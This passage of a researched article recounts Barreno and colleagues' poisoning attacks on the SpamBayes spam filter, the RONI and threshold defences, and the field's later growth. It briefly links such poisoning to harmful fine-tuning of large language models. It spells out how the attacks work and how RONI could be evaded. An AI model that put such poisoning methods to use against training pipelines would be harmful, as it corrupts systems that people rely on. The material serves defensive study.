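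They tried three word lists. One was the dictionary of the spelling checker Aspell, with 98,568 words. Another contained the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of posts from Usenet, an internet discussion system. The third simulated the ideal attack, with every word included. With 101 attack messages, or 1 per cent of the training set, the Usenet list caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36 per cent of ham. Nelson's dissertation has figures for all three lists from a later run, and for a shorter Usenet list:

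| Words in each attack message | Ham misclassified at 1% of training messages |
|---|---|
| Every possible word (simulated) | 96% |
| 90,000 most frequent Usenet words | 37% |
| 25,000 most frequent Usenet words | 19% |
| Aspell dictionary | 18% |

Although it was shorter than the dictionary, the long Usenet list did twice as well because it included slang and common misspellings. The 25,000-word list, about a quarter of the dictionary's length, also did slightly better than the dictionary. Changing the size of the training set or its share of spam made little difference.

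Measured in words, the attack was larger than the figure of 1 per cent suggests. At 2 per cent of messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as the entire original inbox, and the Aspell attack 7 times as many. An average message in the inbox had fewer than 300 words by this count, so an attack message containing the whole dictionary was over 300 times as long. Nelson and colleagues mention the imbalance but argue that the number of messages is easier to notice than the number of words.

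The obvious remedy is to limit message length. Justin Mason suggested training on only a limited number of words from each message in *interesting paper*, a 2008 post to the SpamBayes mailing list. Nelson found that fewer than 1 per cent of the ham messages in the TREC collection had more than 5,000 words, so a limit at that level would affect little legitimate mail, though the collection lacks many attachments and real messages may be longer. An attacker can also split the dictionary across several messages. With a limit of 5,000 words, each copy of the Aspell list would take 20 messages, and 101 copies would take 2,020. The attack would still raise the score of the rare word in the earlier example to about 0.78, but it would be far more conspicuous because the attacker would have to supply about 17 per cent of the training messages instead of 1 per cent.

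The attack also requires the victim to train on the attacker's mail. The main scenario was an organisation that retrains one filter, say every week, on all the mail its members receive. Labelling the attack messages correctly doesn't prevent the attack, because they are spam and the attack depends on the filter learning them as spam. If the victim trains only on the filter's mistakes, the attacker has to write messages that the current filter gets wrong. Nelson and colleagues thought this possible but did not test it. They also assumed that nobody removes suspicious messages from the training set by hand. They did restrict the attacker, who could write any text but could not choose arbitrary headers or get messages trained as ham. They also tested two defences, RONI and adjustable thresholds for the labels.

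### Results of the focused attack

The focused attack has two sets of results, and the later ones are much stronger. In the 2008 workshop paper, the inbox held 5,000 messages, half of them spam, and the attacker tried to block 20 randomly chosen ham messages, one at a time. He guessed each word of the target with a fixed probability. When this probability was 30 per cent, 300 attack messages changed the label of 60 per cent of the targets. Those 300 messages equal 6 per cent of an inbox of 5,000, although the paper gives the figure as 16 per cent of the original training set.

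The experiments in the two dissertations used inboxes of 10,000 messages. Nelson explains that the attacker also now knew a fixed share of the words in each target, rather than a share that varied by chance from message to message, and that every target had more than 100 words. Barreno's dissertation reports these newer experiments, but one sentence still gives the inbox size as 5,000, probably left over from the workshop paper, and his summary repeats the older result of 60 per cent.

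| | Workshop paper | Later experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Initial inbox | 5,000 messages | 10,000 messages |
| Attacker's knowledge | Guesses each word with a fixed probability | Knows a fixed share of the words |
| Targets | 20 ham messages of any length | 20 ham messages of more than 100 words |
| Half the words, about 100 attack messages | 32% of targets misclassified | Over 90% labelled spam or unsure |

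In another of the later tests, where the attacker again knew half the words, the attack changed the label of every target, and 75 per cent were labelled spam. Nelson considers the new set-up a more accurate test. It may also have made the attack look stronger by leaving out short messages, which give the attacker fewer words to work with, so the later rates may not apply to them.

The researchers also looked at individual words in three of the targets. Words that appeared in the attack messages usually rose sharply in score, while the other words fell slightly, because each new spam message without a word makes that word look a little less typical of spam. The rises were much larger than the falls, so the attacker could succeed without knowing most of the message.

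### A third attack and signs of real use

*Misleading learners* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2009), by the same nine authors, added an attack that gets spam into the inbox. The attack drops the assumption that the filter always trains on the attacker's messages as spam. The attacker combines harmless text, for example from a newspaper, with headers like those his later spam will have. If the user lets the filter train on these messages as ham, the filter learns to trust the headers. In the version Nelson describes, SpamBayes normally failed to label about 10 per cent of the attacker's later spam as spam, but this rose to more than 80 per cent when attack messages made up 1 per cent of the training set. Nelson considers this scenario less compelling than the other two, because it relies on users accepting strange messages as legitimate or failing to correct the filter.

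It is unclear whether spammers used any of these methods. Mason noted that a 2004 technical report had described something very similar to the dictionary attack, and that he had not seen spammers use it in the four years since. Nelson later printed four real emails that he found "suspiciously similar" to dictionary or focused attacks. None advertised anything, and three contained many rare words, which a filter trained on these emails would probably treat as evidence of spam. The emails may have been meant to corrupt a filter, but the senders' purpose is unknown.

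## The 2010 article, its later use and Barreno's public record since

The attacks on SpamBayes worked, but they did not show how much effort or knowledge an attacker needs in general. Barreno took up this question in the last chapter of his dissertation in May 2008. Later that year, *Open problems in the security of learning* (Barreno, Bartlett and colleagues, 2008) proposed three directions for research: limits on the influence an adversary can have, the value of the adversary's different capabilities, and techniques for secure learning. The group submitted the journal article *The Security of Machine Learning* in April 2008 and published it in May 2010. The article returned to several of these problems and tested one defence, RONI, in detail.

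### Open problems

Barreno wanted a general way to measure how much work an attack takes and how much a defence adds to it. For Exploratory attacks, he took as a model Lowd and Meek's 2005 study of reverse engineering, which counted the queries, or items, that an attacker submits to probe the classifier. The attacker knows the features, starts with one harmful and one benign example, and looks for the lowest-cost disguise that gets a harmful item through. For linear classifiers with simple cost functions, the number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. *Classifier Evasion* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2011) continued this work on how few queries are enough. Barreno and colleagues thought Causative attacks might be harder to measure, and suggested building on robust statistics and on methods that combine experts.

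Query counts are also relevant to a question Barreno had left open, whether hiding the training data or the features could protect a classifier as fully as a secret key protects a cipher. He noted that Ronald Rivest had compared learning with codebreaking in 1991. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. For linear classifiers, Lowd and Meek's result suggests that hiding the weights is not enough if the attacker can submit queries freely, because the number of queries needed grows polynomially, which is much slower than repeated doubling.

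Another problem was how to value what the attacker knows. Barreno suggested using the focused attack, which succeeds more often as the attacker learns more of the target message. In the 2010 article, the filter labelled 22 per cent of targets spam or unsure when the attacker knew 10 per cent of the target's words, and 94 per cent when he knew half. Most of the gain came from the first half of the words. But if the attacker needs the message to land in the spam folder, the second half is worth more, because the filter labelled 23 per cent of targets spam when he knew half the words and 86 per cent when he knew them all. The value of the same knowledge thus depends on the attacker's goal, which may be why Barreno proposed including it in the cost function of the learning game.

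Some information is worth stealing for its own sake. Barreno's example was a hospital spam filter whose internal state may contain sensitive medical information because it has trained on the medical staff's email. In 2010 he and his colleagues asked for a "theory of information for security" that could measure the harm from such leaks. Counting bits is not enough to measure this harm, because a nine-digit social security number and a nine-digit postal code each contain at most about 30 bits, but revealing the social security number can do far more damage.

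The defender also needs information about the attacker, who has reason to hide because an attack may need time to take effect, and its traces may lead the police to the attacker or help the defender predict the next attack. Barreno suggested that the game account for how much such exposure would hurt the attacker, but expected this to be difficult to estimate.

In the 2010 article, Barreno and colleagues asked whether the security advantages of more complex classifiers outweigh their drawbacks, such as the need for more training data, and left the question open. In 2006 the group had proposed simpler classifiers as a defence against Causative attacks, but some attacks succeed because the classifier is too simple. A filter that checks only single words cannot distinguish the two watch messages in the group's earlier example, but one that also records pairs of neighbouring words can. Anagram,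 an intrusion detector that Ke Wang and colleagues built in 2006, used the same idea. It examined sequences of typically three to seven bytes, which made it harder for an intruder to imitate normal traffic. It also tested randomly chosen parts of each packet separately, so the intruder had to make every part look normal.

### RONI

RONI (Reject On Negative Impact) tests how each new message would affect the filter before the filter trains on it. Nelson and colleagues tried a small version in 2008. They drew 20 training and 50 test messages from the inbox, trained one filter with the new message and one without it, and compared their errors. They repeated this five times and averaged the results. Every dictionary attack message reduced the number of correctly labelled ham messages by at least 6.8, and no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. Any cut-off between these two numbers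 would have caught every attack message without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary ones.

The researchers knew this gap only because they knew which messages were attacks. The 2010 version sets the cut-off from the user's existing mail instead:

1. Set aside 25 ham and 25 spam messages from the inbox as a calibration set.
2. From the remaining 950 or so, draw three pairs of sets, each with 100 messages for training and 100 for a quiz.
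3. For each pair, train one filter on the training messages alone and another on the same messages plus the new one. Record how the new message changes the number of ham and of spam messages that the filter labels correctly in the quiz.
4. Average these changes over the three pairs.
5. Do the same for every message in the calibration set, and calculate the median and standard deviation of the changes.
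6. Reject the new message if its average change, for either ham or spam, is more than three standard deviations below the median.

For example, suppose the calibration messages change the number of correctly labelled ham messages by a median of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. RONI then rejects a new message that lowers that number by four, and accepts one that lowers it by two if its effect on spam is also within the limit.

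RONI rejected every dictionary attack message, whichever word list the attacker used. Without RONI, when attack messages made up 1 per cent of an inbox of about 1,000 messages, the filter correctly labelled only 66 per cent of ham if the attack used the Aspell dictionary, 47 per cent if it used the Usenet list and 5 per cent if it used every possible word. With RONI, the filter correctly labelled 95 per cent in all three cases. Each attack message changed the results by more than five standard deviations, above the cut-off of three.

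The defence also rejected about 3 per cent of ordinary messages. When there was no attack, this reduced the share of ham labelled correctly from 97 to 95 per cent in the article's table, though the text gives the first figure as 98. Most of the additional errors were ham labelled unsure, and only 0.3 per cent of ham was labelled spam. But the share of spam labelled correctly rose from 80 to 87 per cent. Barreno and colleagues suggest that some ordinary messages reduce the filter's accuracy more than they improve it, perhaps because they happen to resemble attack messages.

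RONI was much less effective against the focused attack. It rejected 7 per cent of the attack messages when the attacker knew a tenth of the target's words, and 25 per cent when he knew them all. The table gives the results for 35 attacks at each level of knowledge, again with attack messages making up 1 per cent of the inbox:

| Share of the target's words known | Targets labelled ham, without RONI | Targets labelled ham, with RONI | Targets labelled spam, without RONI | Targets labelled spam, with RONI |
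|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% | 0% | 3% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 6% | 19% | 23% | 20% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% | 79% | 62% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% | 86% | 66% |

This is because RONI can detect only damage that shows up in the quiz. A dictionary attack raises the scores of words throughout the user's mail, so almost any sample of ham reveals it. A focused attack targets one message that has not yet arrived. If a contractor poisons the filter against a rival's bid, the older mail in the quiz may contain few of the bid's distinctive words. An attacker who knows more of the target message includes more words that also occur in other mail, which probably explains why RONI caught more of the better-informed attacks.

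In the last row, RONI removed a quarter of the attack messages and saved about a fifth of the targets. If it had removed a quarter of the messages from every attack, the remaining three quarters would probably still have blocked nearly all the targets. It seems more likely that RONI stopped some attacks almost completely and had little effect on the others, depending on how much the target resembled the user's other mail.

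In his dissertation, Barreno asks the related question of whether data about one user help more against Targeted attacks and data from many users help more against Indiscriminate ones. He had no conclusive evidence either way. For RONI, a quiz set drawn from the victim's own mail seems more likely to contain a message like the target than a set drawn from a whole company's mail, but the group did not test this.

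RONI also made training about a hundred times slower in the experiments, because the program trained several complete filters for each message. Some of this work looks avoidable. SpamBayes learns by counting words, so a program could add one message to the existing counts instead of starting again. Barreno and colleagues also saw room for improvement, and left open whether the defence is worth the extra computation in practice. They warned that RONI might reject the first examples of a new kind of spam if those resemble the user's ham more than older spam does.

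The procedure has two further weaknesses. It assumes that the existing inbox is clean, so an attacker whose messages are already there can distort both the quiz and the cut-off. It also judges each message alone, so an attacker could divide a dictionary among many messages, each too weak to fail the test, and rely on their combined effect. The attackers in the 2010 experiments did not try to evade RONI, so its perfect score against dictionary attacks applies only to attackers who ignore the defence.

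### Adjustable thresholds

The 2008 spam paper also tested a defence that leaves the attack messages in the training set and adjusts the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of ham, but it tends to raise the scores of spam as well. Suppose it moves a typical ham message from 0.05 to 0.50 and a typical spam message from 0.95 to 0.99. With its default thresholds of 0.15 and 0.9, SpamBayes would now label the ham unsure, but a threshold of 0.7 would still separate the ham from the spam.

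To find new thresholds, Nelson and colleagues trained the filter on half of the training messages and used it to score the other half. For any possible threshold t, they then calculated

g(t) = s / (s + h)

Here s is the number of spam messages that score below t, and h is the number of ham messages that score above it, so g is the share of spam among the messages on the wrong side of t. It is close to 0 when t is very low and close to 1 when t is very high. One version of the defence sets the threshold between ham and unsure where g equals 0.05, with 19 misplaced ham messages for each misplaced spam message. It sets the threshold between unsure and spam where g equals 0.95, with the reverse ratio. The other version uses 0.10 and 0.90, which makes the unsure range narrower.

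With this defence, the filter never labelled ham as spam, even under heavy dictionary attacks, and labelled only a moderate amount unsure. But it also labelled almost all spam unsure, even when attack messages made up just 1 per cent of the inbox. A user who reads the unsure folder would still have to sort through nearly all the spam by hand. The paper calls both defences successful in its conclusion, but says in its results section that this one "failed to adequately separate ham and spam". The 2010 article kept RONI and dropped the adjustable thresholds.

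### Later use of the classification

The 2010 article appeared in a special issue of *Machine Learning* on adversarial environments, which followed a 2007 workshop on the subject. By then several groups were working on attacks on learning systems, and some had started before Barreno's. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues described a game between a spammer and a filter, and Gregory Wittel and Felix Wu studied how spammers could evade filters by adding common words. This work is a good reason to date the field to 2004 instead of 2006, and Kearns and Li's theoretical work is older still.

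The SpamBayes attacks were also not the first Causative Availability attacks. In 2006, Simon Chung and Aloysius Mok published one against Autograph, a system that writes rules for blocking computer worms. Their attacker first behaves suspiciously enough for Autograph to start learning from his traffic. He then sends traffic that resembles legitimate requests, so Autograph writes rules that block legitimate requests too. In the same year, James Newsome, Brad Karp and Dawn Song proposed adding harmless features to malicious traffic so that a detector learns to block benign traffic with the same features. They speculated briefly about using this method against spam filters. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that their own attacks were similar, but pointed out that Newsome's group had not tested the idea on a real system.

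Barreno's group contributed a classification that could describe all these attacks in the same terms. The 2010 article presented it as "a common language for thinking and writing about secure learning". In 2011, Huang and colleagues added a privacy category, which covers leaks like the one in the hospital example.

The common language spread slowly. *SoK* (2016), a survey of the field, described research as fragmented across machine learning, security, statistics and the theory of computation, with few efforts to develop a unified vocabulary. The distinction between attacks during training and attacks on a finished system has lasted better than the names Barreno's group gave it. Researchers now usually call the first kind "poisoning" and the main form of the second kind "evasion". Harmful fine-tuning, an attack on large language models, is closely related to poisoning. The attacker adds malicious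 examples to the data for a later round of training.

An online guide from the technology publisher O'Reilly lists RONI, still under that name, among the ways to protect a model against poisoned data and refers readers to the 2010 article. The guide describes RONI as removing training data that "decrease prediction accuracy", but omits the comparison with ordinary messages. Without that comparison, RONI would also discard many harmless examples that happen to lower accuracy slightly.

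Joseph, Nelson, Rubinstein and Tygar later wrote the group's own account, a book on adversarial machine learning. It cites Barreno's dissertation and the papers of 2006 and 2010, but he did not co-write it. Its closing part, *Adversarial Machine Learning Challenges* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019), describes the security of learning as a new subfield of research. By then Nelson was at Google and Rubinstein at the University of Melbourne, while Joseph and Tygar were still at Berkeley.

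### Barreno's record after Berkeley

Public sources show much less about Barreno's career after his doctorate. As of April 2024, the 2010 article was his latest paper listed in dblp. He may have continued doing research, because dblp is incomplete and much work in industry is never published.

The 2010 article gives Berkeley postal and email addresses for Barreno, but these are poor evidence of where he worked that year. The authors submitted the article on 8 April 2008, before he had finished his doctorate, and may have kept the original addresses when they revised it two years later.

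The Mathematics Genealogy Project's page for Justin Douglas Tygar, Barreno's later adviser, does not list Barreno among Tygar's students. It does list a Sean Smith, who received his doctorate from Carnegie Mellon in 1994 and is very probably the Sean W. Smith who advised Barreno's undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth.

Searches for biographies and patents under Barreno's name found no job or patent after his time at Berkeley that could reliably be linked to him.

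The sources on his career also contain no statement by him on AI risk or AI policy. His dissertation comes closest when it mentions "regulatory compliance" as a reason to keep a filter's training data secret, but that remark concerns an organisation's duty to protect confidential information, not whether or how governments should regulate AI. His warnings about attackers concern people who manipulate spam filters and intrusion detectors, and do not show what he thinks about the dangers of more capable systems.
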